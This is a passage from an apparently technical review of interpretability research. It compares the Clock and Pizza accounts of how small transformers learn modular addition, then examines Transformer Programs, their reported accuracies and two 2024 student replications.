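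Among one-layer networks of fixed width, most networks were Pizzas at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones. The transition occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks, along an almost straight border. Zhong and colleagues explained that widening a network makes its linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight is still a single number. They drew the border using logistic regression but did not give its position numerically.

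The border between Clocks and Pizzas also depends on the cut-off. The paper gives the typical range of distance irrelevance as 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks, but one regression used a cut-off of 0.6. A network at 0.5 would therefore count as a Clock by the typical ranges and as a Pizza in the regression. The paper calls the transitions sharp but also describes a continuous change, with possible hybrids in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

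Networks with ordinary attention (α = 1) do not always learn a Clock. Zhong and colleagues found one of width 1,024 that met their definition of a Pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They found it "after several tries", so it may not be typical of that width.

Most networks in the sweep were neither clean Clocks nor clean Pizzas. The main diagram includes only runs with perfect validation accuracy and circular embeddings. The circularity test was passed by 34% of the one-layer networks and by 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the paper leaves their detailed analysis to future work. The diagram therefore shows which algorithm to expect if a network is circular, but not which algorithm training produces in general.

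Some of the excluded networks may still use circular embeddings. The circularity test requires each of the four main directions of the embeddings to follow a single frequency, so a network could fail just because its circles are mixed together in those directions. Plotting waves of different frequencies against one another produces looping curves, so the shape of the embeddings alone is not enough to tell whether a network failed for this reason.

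Zhong and colleagues still saw Clocks, Pizzas and a transition between them when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign. The results differed more in networks without attention that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. In these networks, circular embeddings were rarer and distance irrelevance was generally very high.

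### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues had shown that the MLP doubles the angle mainly by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how its neurons do this. They used constant-attention transformers modulo 59. (Their paper reverses the attention-rate scale, so that 0 means ordinary attention.)

Each neuron in their account has a phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its output is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)). Its weight towards answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

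∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The neurons act like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. With enough of them, the half-angle on the left becomes the full angle on the right.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error without running the MLP on every pair of numbers. That limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, but a description that missed what the MLP does would be unlikely to give any useful limit.

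Yip and colleagues checked networks trained from 151 random seeds with otherwise identical settings. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons failed to match. Among the 100 matching networks, 78 also had output phases close to twice the input phases at every key frequency. Their claim that the phenomenon appears in most trained models is fair if small departures are allowed, but 78 of the 151 networks (52%) passed both checks in full.

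For the network they studied most closely, the Clock formula fit the logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 versus 0.86. This was surprising because the network's attention was constant, so it could not have used attention to multiply the inputs.

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves add a term that is strongest where the Pizza factor is near zero, which removes much of the dependence on a − b. When the team isolated the part of the computation that uses absolute values, the Pizza formula again fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85.

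The extra term has the same form as the companion circles that Zhong and colleagues found. Their network barely depended on these circles by the end of training, but in Yip and colleagues' network they changed the shape of the logits. The training settings may explain this difference. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 for 20,000 passes through the data, and Yip and colleagues used 0.01 for 10,000. If weight decay removes companion circles, as Zhong and colleagues suspected, more should remain in Yip and colleagues' network. Neither paper tests this by varying weight decay alone.

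This finding weakens one part of the evidence for the Clock. A close fit to cos(w(a+b−c)) in the logits, like the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported, can occur whether the network multiplied the embeddings or averaged them and corrected the result later, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it did.

### The case for one algorithm

The two-algorithm result seemed to count against the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) defended the hypothesis by describing the networks more abstractly.

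The argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If you know a number's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, you know the number modulo 12. A neuron that computes a wave of frequency 4 modulo 12 gives the same value for 0, 3, 6 and 9, which all leave remainder 0 when divided by 3. A wave of frequency 3 gives the same value for 0, 4 and 8, which all leave remainder 0 when divided by 4. Each of these sets is called a coset, and 0 is the only number in both.

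This does not work directly for a prime modulus such as 59, because it has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly but not identically. For example, modulo 12, a cosine wave of frequency 5 peaks at 0 and reaches 87% of its peak at 5 and 7. A wave of frequency 1 also peaks at 0 but is next highest at 1 and 11. Since 0 is the only number at which both waves are high, their sum is largest there.

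In the general algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies. Neurons at the same frequency have different phases, so they respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the network adds up their outputs. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

They also proved how many frequencies are enough. With modulus n and m frequencies drawn at random, the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

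m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A 90% chance of a margin of one tenth of the top logit (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1) requires five frequencies for n = 59 and six for n = 113, close to the three to five that trained networks usually use. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, so it stays small even for large moduli.

To test the idea, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The transformers had the same constant or ordinary attention as those of Zhong and colleagues. The experiments covered prime and composite moduli, several learning rates and 12 values of weight decay. The group fitted each first-layer neuron with what they call a simple neuron, whose input before the ReLU is one wave in a plus one wave in b, both at the same frequency:

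cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

They then replaced neurons with their fitted versions and measured accuracy again. This is a stronger test than a good fit, because small errors in many neurons could add up to wrong answers. First-layer neurons fitted well in every architecture, and in many MLPs they could replace the neurons in all layers and keep 100% accuracy. But in transformers with more than one layer, some neurons after the first layer also contained waves in a + b, as the Clock requires, and simple neurons no longer fitted well.

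The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus for Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs alike, in line with the theorem. The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use every available frequency, about n/2. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. So even on their account, changing the architecture can greatly alter the solution.

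Both the Clock and the Pizza fit the general algorithm, since both add up waves of a few frequencies that all peak at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can compute their features by "very different pizza or clock circuits". They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points to visit in a queue or in a linked list. Their result is therefore compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues reported.

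### The shape of the first layer

A second paper from largely the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the bolder claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

They examine the shape that the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form together over all 59 × 59 pairs of numbers. If every neuron is simple and has equal phases for a and b, these inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, so the shape is a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons carry the two positions separately and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A network whose attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, would produce a circle.

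The researchers first examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one classified as a Pizza and the other as a Clock. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within the frequency they analysed, and both formed a disc. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute because it comes from the original weights, but it covers only one frequency in one network of each type.

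They trained a larger sample of one-layer networks of four kinds: with constant attention, with ordinary attention, and with MLPs that either add the two embeddings or concatenate them. The paper gives the sample size both as 703 networks across the four kinds and as 703 of each kind, which would total 2,812. For every neuron, they found the input pair (a, b) that activates it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b after adjusting for frequency.

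Neurons in both kinds of transformer clustered near the diagonal, while those in MLPs with joined embeddings spread widely. The researchers compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and the MLPs with joined embeddings. The difference between the two kinds of transformer was small but statistically significant.

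Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, from one to three layers, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. Software for computing Betti numbers can miss a small hole and mistake a ring for a disc, and they found this error in every logit disc they checked by hand. The analysis of the released networks also supports the disc in the first layer.

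The evidence that the two kinds of transformer are equivalent is weaker on the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. The two kinds overlapped on both measures, but the discrepancy was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a "very strong difference", and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Ordinary attention evidently changes something about the computation, even if the first layer still looks like a disc.

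The newer study also changed the training conditions. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the table, processed all the training examples at once and used strong weight decay. The newer study trained on 90% in batches of 59, with very little weight decay. It also gave the two kinds of transformer different learning rates and weight decay, so they differed in more than attention. These differences make the close match in phases more impressive, but they also make the remaining gaps harder to attribute to attention.

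### Facts or levels of description

Part of the disagreement is about the level at which to describe a mechanism. If the algorithm is defined as combining waves from a few frequencies until one answer stands out, the Clock and the Pizza are the same. If the definition includes how the network obtains cos(w(a+b)), they are different, because the Clock multiplies the embeddings while the Pizza averages them and doubles the angle. Neither definition is wrong, but the more abstract one leaves more open, so it is more likely to hold when the seed or architecture changes and less useful for predicting how a particular network behaves. For example, it can't be used to predict that 9 and 3 are harder to add than 8 and 6.

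Some apparent contradictions also arise because the groups measured at different points in the network. Nanda and colleagues fitted second-degree polynomials to neurons' outputs after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted first-degree waves to their inputs before it. The ReLU creates products of waves from a sum of waves, so both fits can hold for the same neuron. Similarly, first-layer activity can depend on a − b while the logits hardly do, if other waves compensate, as they did in the networks of Yip and colleagues.

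It is still unclear whether ordinary attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP begins. Zhong and colleagues described attention as performing the multiplication, but the disc is strong evidence against that in the first layer. Nanda and colleagues had made the weaker claim that attention and the MLP do the work together, which the newer results do not refute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few first-layer neurons with second-order waves, only in transformers with ordinary attention, and concluded that attention acts as a weak non-linearity. In a separate summary, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they report that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Clock does not occur in practice, unless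 "Clock" means only a first layer that has already finished the sum.

On this evidence, the attention rate probably moves networks along a continuum, from averaging alone to averaging with some multiplication. The sweep by Zhong and colleagues is good evidence that settings change the computation, but weaker evidence that there are two separate algorithms. Neither they nor Nanda and colleagues appear to have published a reply. A direct test would repeat Zhong and colleagues' sweep with the original training settings and measure the shape of the first layer at every attention rate, including in the two-thirds of one-layer networks that the circularity filter removed.

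## Transformer Programs and the accuracies first reported (2023)

The groups that studied modular addition had to reconstruct each algorithm from ordinary weights, and they still disagreed about what they had found. Friedman and colleagues designed Transformer Programs to avoid this reconstruction. Someone who repeats the training can read the new network's code as well as measure its accuracy.

### Named variables and gates

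A Transformer Program keeps each piece of information in its own part of the residual stream, whereas in an ordinary transformer the contributions of different components can overlap. Each piece is a named variable with a fixed number of possible values, k. The variable is stored as a one-hot vector, meaning that one of its k numbers is 1 and the rest are 0. With k = 4, the third value is 0 0 1 0.

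Every position starts with two variables, its token and its position number. An attention head doesn't add its output to these but appends it as a new variable:

xᵢ = [xᵢ₋₁ ; h(xᵢ₋₁)]

A network with only heads of this kind therefore ends with (2 + L × H) × k numbers per position, and nothing overwrites an earlier variable.

Each head has three gates, and each gate is a one-hot vector that selects one of the available variables for the head to read. The query gate selects the variable that a position uses to search, the key gate selects the variable it searches over, and the value gate selects the variable it copies once it finds a match.

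A predicate matrix then defines what counts as a match. Each of its k rows corresponds to one query value and contains a single 1 that marks the key value to look for. If several positions match, the head copies from the nearest, treating its own position as the farthest. If none match, it copies from a marker at the start of the sequence.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers and one head per layer. The network reads alternating letters and numbers and must output the number that followed the current letter earlier in the sequence. For the input a2c1a, the answer is 2. The first head uses position numbers as both query and key, and its predicate matches each position with the one before it. Each position receives a copy of the previous token, so the position holding 2 also holds "a". The second head searches those copies for the current letter. From the final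 "a", it finds the position holding 2 and copies the 2. The network answered every held-out example correctly.

### Counting heads and lookup tables

The heads described so far are categorical, because each copies one of k possible values. Numerical heads instead add up the values from all matching positions. One extra input variable equals 1 everywhere, so a head that matches each token with every occurrence of the same token and sums this variable counts how often the token occurs. In the list 3 1 3 3, every position holding a 3 gets the count 3. One such head does most of the computation for the Histogram task, in which the model must output these counts.

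The predicate still allows only one key value per query value, so a single head cannot select every number smaller than the current one, a comparison that hand-written RASP programs use to sort. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues tried predicates with several matches per row and found that these performed about as well but were harder to understand.

Each MLP reads two variables and returns one new categorical variable. During training it is an ordinary small network, but its inputs have few possible values. With k = 8 there are 64 combinations, so the script can run the MLP on all of them and save the results as a lookup table. Counts are bounded too, since a first-layer head can't count more positions than the input has.

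The last step is a linear classifier, which is not discrete. It gives each value of each variable a real-valued weight for each possible answer, adds up the weights and returns the answer with the highest total. The code shows exactly which features the network computes, but a reader also needs a table of weights to see how those features lead to an answer.

### Training with soft choices

Gradient descent works by making small changes to weights, but a gate either selects a variable or doesn't, so gradient descent can't train it directly. Trying every option is also impractical. In the letter-and-number network, k is 10 and the first head chooses between two variables at each of three gates, so there are 2³ × 10¹⁰, or 80 billion, possible versions of that head.

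Friedman and colleagues therefore train a score for each option and replace the hard choice with a mixture called Gumbel-Softmax. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, a later modification of the method, give the weight on option i as

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where zᵢ is the trained score, gᵢ is random noise and τ is the temperature. Take two options with scores 2 and 1, and ignore the noise for a moment. At τ = 3 the mixture is 58% to 42%, at τ = 1 it is 73% to 27%, and at τ = 0.01 practically all the weight is on the first option.

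The noise makes the network try different options. At a very low temperature, each draw selects almost entirely one option, but the second option is still selected in 27% of draws. After training, the hard model always takes the option with the highest score. It behaves like the networks sampled during training if the scores are far apart by then, but it may behave quite differently if many choices are still split 73 to 27. Lee and colleagues later measured large losses on addition when trained models were converted to hard ones.

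Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, multiplying it by the same factor at every update. It therefore halves about every 30 passes and falls below 1 after 48. Changing the length of training also changes the annealing rate, so training for half as long with the same start and end temperatures makes the temperature fall twice as fast.

### From weights to Python

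The conversion turns each predicate into a list of conditions. In simplified form, one head from a network that sorts numbers looks like this:

```
def symbol_to_find(position):
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return "4"
```

The script merges conditions that lead to the same result and removes branches the program can never reach. This shortened the best program for Dyck-1, a bracket-matching task, from 9,975 lines to 892, and the best Histogram program from 324 to 160.

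The Python program computes the same function as the hard model, so the conversion loses no accuracy. Unlike a fitted formula for modular addition, the code accounts for the whole mechanism. But someone still has to work out what hundreds of lines do together.

### The 2023 protocol and its scores

The tasks come from Weiss and colleagues. Five of them use lists of symbols: Reverse, Sort, Histogram, Double histogram and Most-Freq. In Double histogram, the network counts how many distinct symbols occur as often as the current one. In Most-Freq, it lists the distinct symbols from most to least frequent, with ties going to whichever appeared first, so 3 1 1 2 becomes 1 3 2. The other two tasks use strings of brackets, with one type of bracket in Dyck-1 and two in Dyck-2. At every position, the network must report whether the string so far is balanced, could still become balanced or is already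 broken.

For each task, Friedman and colleagues sampled 20,000 inputs and split them into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They trained with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 0.05. Their grid search covered models with two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer and two or four MLPs per layer. Half of the heads and half of the MLPs were categorical, and the rest were numerical. They trained with five random seeds, chose the run with the best validation accuracy and reported its token accuracy on the test set.

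They also repeated the experiment with categorical components only. In the table, L/H/M gives the size of the winning network.

| Task | Both kinds: L/H/M | Token accuracy | Categorical only: L/H/M | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1/4/2 | 100.0% | 3/8/4 | 83.20% |
| Sort | 3/8/4 | 99.83% | 3/2/2 | 99.99% |
| Reverse | 3/8/2 | 99.79% | 3/8/4 | 99.75% |
| Dyck-1 | 3/8/2 | 99.30% | 3/8/4 | 99.43% |
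| Dyck-2 | 3/4/4 | 99.09% | 3/4/2 | 99.17% |
| Double histogram | 3/4/2 | 98.40% | 2/8/2 | 55.89% |
| Most-Freq | 3/8/4 | 75.69% | 3/8/4 | 64.13% |

Each score in the main experiment is the best of 40 runs, from eight configurations with five seeds each. Choosing the run on validation data and scoring it on separate test data keeps the selection from inflating its test score. But the table gives no average or spread, so readers can't tell how typical that run was. Lai-Dang and colleagues list only 66.78% for the original method on Double histogram, which shows that the method doesn't always reach the high score.

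Removing the counting heads hurt the three tasks that depend on counting, as expected. Accuracy on Sort was just as high without them, so a high Sort score is not evidence that a network sorts by counting. The winning categorical-only Sort network was also much smaller, with two heads per layer instead of eight, so the sizes in the table are better read as those of the winning runs than as the sizes the tasks need.

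Scoring individual tokens instead of whole answers makes little difference for Sort but a large difference for Most-Freq. If the test lists had at most six values each, Sort's score of 99.83% means that at most about 20 positions were wrong and at least 99% of the lists were sorted entirely correctly. Most-Freq's score of 75.69% is compatible with any share of fully correct rankings from zero to about three quarters. When Lee and colleagues scored whole answers, a Most-Freq network with 82.89% token accuracy got only 16.45% of the answers right.

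### Gaps that a replicator meets

The best Histogram network has one layer, but the stated grid starts at two. The best categorical-only Sort network has two heads per layer, but the grid starts at four. If the paper listed only half the heads, that Sort network would have four per layer, but the networks listed with eight would have 16. Perhaps the actual search was wider than the paper describes. A grid that also included one layer and two heads would have 18 configurations and 90 runs per task, so a replicator who trains 40 networks would be comparing the best of 40 runs with the best of 90.

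The stated grid also can't show whether larger networks would do better, because with only two values per setting, every configuration is at an edge. Except for Histogram, all six winning networks in the main experiment have three layers, the maximum. If depth made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 64. The Most-Freq network has the largest value of all three settings, so its 75.69% accuracy may reflect a limit of the grid rather than of the method.

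Friedman and colleagues chose the learning rate, training length and temperatures before the main grid search, based on initial experiments on the same tasks. This is normal practice, but the grid search never varies these settings, so a replicator can't learn from its results how much the scores depend on them.

The protocol for Sort and Reverse calls for 20,000 different inputs, but only 19,530 seem to be possible. Lee and colleagues, who inherited the set-up, list the possible inputs as one to six symbols from an alphabet of five, and the published Sort program handles the same five numbers. The other three of the eight vocabulary entries are markers for the start, the end and padding. The number of possible inputs is therefore 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = 19,530, so the dataset either was smaller than stated or contained repeats. If there were no repeats between the splits, training on 16,000 inputs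 would cover 82% of all possible inputs. The test score would then be weak evidence of whether the network had learned a general method for sorting.

### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

Friedman and colleagues also trained new networks on larger versions of five tasks, first with inputs of up to 16 positions, then also with a vocabulary of 16. The networks saw long inputs during training, so this does not test length generalisation.

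Most scores fell in their preliminary results. Reverse dropped from 99.8% to 72.2% with the longer inputs, and to 60.3% when the vocabulary was also larger. Sort fell from almost 100% to 99.5% and then 91.6%, and Most-Freq from 77.3% to 75.7% and then 53.1%. Histogram stayed at 100%. The original group's best score on Double histogram at the original size also differed by about 1.5 points, at 99.92% in those preliminary runs and 98.40% in the table above.

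Ordinary transformers also got worse on the larger tasks, but by much less. In the hardest setting, their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher than that of Transformer Programs. In their abstract, Friedman and colleagues describe Transformer Programs as "performing on par with standard Transformers of comparable size". On algorithmic tasks, this holds only for short inputs and small vocabularies.

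Part of the difficulty is probably the number of possible settings. Each variable needs enough values to cover the longest input and the whole vocabulary, so increasing either to 16 raises k from 8 to 16. A predicate matrix has 8⁸ possible settings (about 17 million) when k = 8 and 16¹⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) when k = 16. The training set also covers a much smaller share of the possible inputs, because its size stayed the same. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

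### Reversal with parts set by hand

To find out where training fails, Friedman and colleagues took Reverse at length and vocabulary 16 and wrote down a solution with two layers and one head per layer. The first head finds the marker at the end of the string and copies its position number. The MLP subtracts the current position from that number, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. (A categorical head copies from a single place, so it can't find the length by averaging as the RASP program does.)

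They then set some components to this solution before training and started the rest at random. The components they could set this way were each head's gates, each head's predicate and the MLP's choice of inputs. The inner weights of the MLP and the classifier always started at random. They trained each version with three seeds for 100 passes through the data.

| Settings that started at random | Token accuracy of the three runs |
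|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| None of them | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| MLP's choice of inputs | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| First head's predicate | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| First head's gates | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Second head's gates | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The architecture can represent a good solution, but training from a random start didn't find it. Weiss and colleagues had trained ordinary transformers at the sizes given by their RASP programs, and most reached 99.5% accuracy or more. Their network for Reverse had attention patterns much like the program's, though it seemed to compute the length differently. The difficulty with Transformer Programs therefore seems to come from learning discrete choices rather than from the task.

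Friedman and colleagues summarise their results more strongly than the numbers allow. They write that the network fails if even one component of either attention layer is initialised randomly, but succeeds if only the MLP is. The results for the first head's predicate don't fit this summary. When that predicate was initialised randomly, one run reached 99.1%, better than any run with a random MLP. The other two scored 83.9% and 78.2%, close to the 80.8% of one run in which every setting was correct from the start. The table in their slides has the same figures. With three seeds per row and a spread of 19 points in the best row, the experiment can't show that randomly initialising the first predicate lowers accuracy.

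The other three attention components mattered a great deal. The first predicate may be easier to learn because all its rows have the same correct answer, the end marker, while the second must match each of 16 values with itself. Starting with random gates in the second head gave lower scores than starting with everything random, so a partly correct network can apparently be a worse starting point than a fully random one.

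### Heuristics in the Sort program

The paper's explanation of how a Transformer Program sorts is based on a smaller network than the one in the results table. The smaller network had two layers with four heads each, scored above 99% and was converted into about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier weights. The network in the table, which scored best on Sort, had three layers with eight heads. Its code is public, but the paper doesn't explain how it works, so someone who retrains that configuration can compare scores but has no published explanation of the algorithm to compare with.

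In the smaller network, Friedman and colleagues found a variety of heuristics instead of a textbook sorting method. For example, the head shown in the code above checks at the first two output positions whether the list contains a 1, and if so raises the score for answering 1 there. At the next four positions it does the same for 4, the largest number. This often helps because small numbers tend to come early in a sorted list. For the list 0 0 0 1, however, it wrongly raises the score for 1 at the first two positions, and other features have to outweigh it. A pair of heads in different layers passes tokens from early positions to later ones and back.

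A Double histogram program uses a shortcut that relies on the inputs being short. One of its MLPs only checks whether the current symbol occurs more than once, and if it does, the classifier is more likely to answer 1 or 2. In a list of seven, at most two symbols can occur three times each. In a list of 16, more can, so the shortcut becomes less reliable.

The published circuit for Dyck-2 is also only part of an algorithm. One head copies the previous bracket, an MLP checks whether the current bracket closes it with the wrong type, and a second-layer head passes any such error to later positions. This catches "(}" but not "({}}", where the mismatched brackets aren't adjacent. The program gets such cases wrong unless another part of it handles them.

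These claims about particular networks are well supported, because anyone can run the code and check them. They are narrower than the abstract's statement that the programs are easy to interpret, and Friedman and colleagues concede in their slides that computer code can still be difficult to understand. The analysis also includes statistics across tasks, such as the 79% of first-layer categorical heads that use the position number as their query. Those figures come from one three-layer, eight-head network per task, so a replicator can't tell from them whether a network trained with a second seed would sort with the same heuristics.

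## Two replications of Transformer Programs (2024)

In 2024, two student groups retrained Transformer Programs using the code Friedman and colleagues had released. *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues) repeated the grid search over a wider range of sizes. *Reproduction Blog* (Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues) trained networks of the published sizes on the original tasks without a search. The groups got similar scores on most of the tasks they shared, but on Double histogram one reached 99.67% and the other 64.11% with networks of the same size.

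Both groups published on HackMD, a website for shared notes. Sochirca and colleagues wrote their report for a deep learning course at TU Delft, and Oosterlaar and colleagues signed theirs as "Group 8". Neither group reports which random seeds it used, and Sochirca and colleagues don't say how many. Oosterlaar and colleagues show their main results as an image, but the page's source contains a hidden text version of the table. This version may be an earlier draft, because three tasks do best with four layers in it, while the group mentions two such tasks in the report. The exact scores quoted for Oosterlaar and colleagues come from the hidden table, so they are less certain than the overall pattern, which the group also describes in words.

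### A wider grid

Oosterlaar and colleagues searched the same 48 configurations that Lee and colleagues later used, with 1 to 4 layers, 2 to 16 heads and 2 to 8 MLPs per layer. They ran five seeds for each configuration, or 240 runs per task, compared with 40 in the grid that Friedman and colleagues describe. They left the other hyperparameters unchanged and, like the original group, reported the test accuracy of the run with the best validation accuracy. They worked from a tidied version of the original code, so any errors in that code could have carried over.

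| Task | Published L/H/M | Published accuracy | Rerun at that size | Best L/H/M in the wider grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3/8/2 | 99.79% | 99.89% | 4/16/2 | 99.99% |
| Histogram | 1/4/2 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 1/2/2 | 100.00% |
| Double histogram | 3/4/2 | 98.40% | 99.67% | 2/8/8 | 99.99% |
| Sort | 3/8/4 | 99.83% | 100.00% | 1/8/4 | 100.00% |
| Most-Freq | 3/8/4 | 75.69% | 82.39% | 4/16/8 | 83.14% |
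| Dyck-1 | 3/8/2 | 99.30% | 99.65% | 3/16/8 | 99.94% |
| Dyck-2 | 3/4/4 | 99.09% | 99.22% | 4/4/4 | 99.64% |

At the published sizes, six of the seven tasks scored higher than in the paper. Oosterlaar and colleagues doubted that this was a coincidence but had no explanation. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. The result is a little more surprising than that because Friedman and colleagues published the size that scored best in their search for each task. The published scores were therefore probably partly due to luck, and a rerun with five new seeds should more often score lower.

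Most of the differences are tiny, but Most-Freq rose by 6.7 points. The original Most-Freq winner was at the top of its grid, so a larger network might have done much better. The wider grid then added only another 0.75 points, even though its winner had the largest available value for all three settings. This suggests that larger networks don't do much better, at least up to four layers and 16 heads. The other tasks gained even less from the wider grid, and some gain was likely anyway, because the comparison is between the best of 240 runs and the best of five.

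Oosterlaar and colleagues found best settings that differed from the original group's on every task, often at the edge of even the wider grid, and concluded that more complex models seem to perform better. These positions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because most configurations in the grid lie on an edge. Five of the seven best configurations in the hidden table have at least one setting at its maximum, and seven configurations picked at random would include 4.4 such cases on average. When many configurations score close to 100%, small differences between runs determine which one scores highest.

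### Sorting with a single layer

The most informative result of the wider search was a one-layer network that sorted with 100% accuracy. In the sorting network that Friedman and colleagues explained, a second-layer head used the output of a first-layer head, and together they moved tokens along the list. A one-layer network can't contain that circuit, so it must sort in some other way.

There is an exact one-layer solution. Let C(u) be the number of entries in the list that are at most u. Position p of the sorted list should then hold the smallest value v for which C(v) is at least p. The final classifier can find it by giving each candidate value the score

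score(v) = v · (p − ½) − ( C(0) + C(1) + … + C(v − 1) )

Going from v to v + 1 changes the score by p − ½ − C(v). This change is positive while fewer than p entries are at most v, and negative afterwards, so the score rises until v reaches the right answer and then falls. For the list 3 1 3 0 and position 3, the values 0 to 4 have scores 0, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 1. The value 3 scores highest, and it is in position 3 of the sorted list 0 1 3 3.

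The score is a sum of one term that depends on the position and others that depend on counts, so a linear classifier can compute it. With five possible values, the network needs to count the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s, and each count takes one numerical head. The winning network in the hidden table had eight heads, four of them numerical, which is the number this solution needs. This match doesn't show that the network sorts this way, because Oosterlaar and colleagues didn't analyse its code, and Friedman and colleagues had already trained networks that sort without counting heads.

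### Testing on longer inputs

Oosterlaar and colleagues also tested length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. They followed Zhou and colleagues, whose work on RASP-L, a variant of RASP, links success on longer inputs to having learned the underlying algorithm. They trained on inputs of 1 to n symbols and tested on inputs of n + 1 to n + 10, for n = 10, 20, 30 and 40. In the bracket tasks all strings have the same length, so they trained at length n and tested at 2n. They used the published sizes and trained five networks per setting, this time reporting the mean and standard deviation instead of the best run.

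Longer training inputs improved results on the longer test inputs for Sort, Most-Freq, Double histogram and both bracket tasks. Oosterlaar and colleagues suggested that varied lengths might lead a network to learn the algorithm instead of heuristics. However, the test also gets easier as n grows. With n = 10, the test inputs have 11 to 20 symbols. If these lengths are equally common, 65% of the positions in the test set also occurred in training. With n = 40, the share is 88%. A network that was right at every position seen in training and wrong at every new one would therefore improve from 65% to 88%.

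The bracket tasks avoid this problem because half of the positions are new at every n, but a network can get high token accuracy on them partly by answering "broken" often. Once a string is broken it stays broken, and half of the strings in the original data are random. A random string with one type of bracket has an 18% chance of still being unbroken after 20 brackets and a 13% chance after 40, so "broken" is the right answer at many positions in long strings.

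The group credited the partial success to the one-hot encoding of positions, which they considered less limited at unseen lengths than the usual encodings. This seems doubtful because when a head uses position numbers as its query, its predicate has a separate row for each position, and training on short inputs never adjusts the rows for later positions. Good results on longer inputs are more likely when heads match tokens and ignore positions. Histogram fits this explanation, since it relies mainly on a single token-matching head and its accuracy on longer inputs was about the same as on the training data.

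As the training inputs for Reverse got longer, the networks failed to learn even the training data, so the question of length generalisation did not arise. Oosterlaar and colleagues couldn't explain this, given that Reverse had done well in the grid search. But it is consistent with the 2023 results, in which Friedman and colleagues also saw performance on Reverse get much worse at length 16. Their experiment with hand-set components suggested that training has trouble finding the right attention patterns.

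### Addition with and without hints

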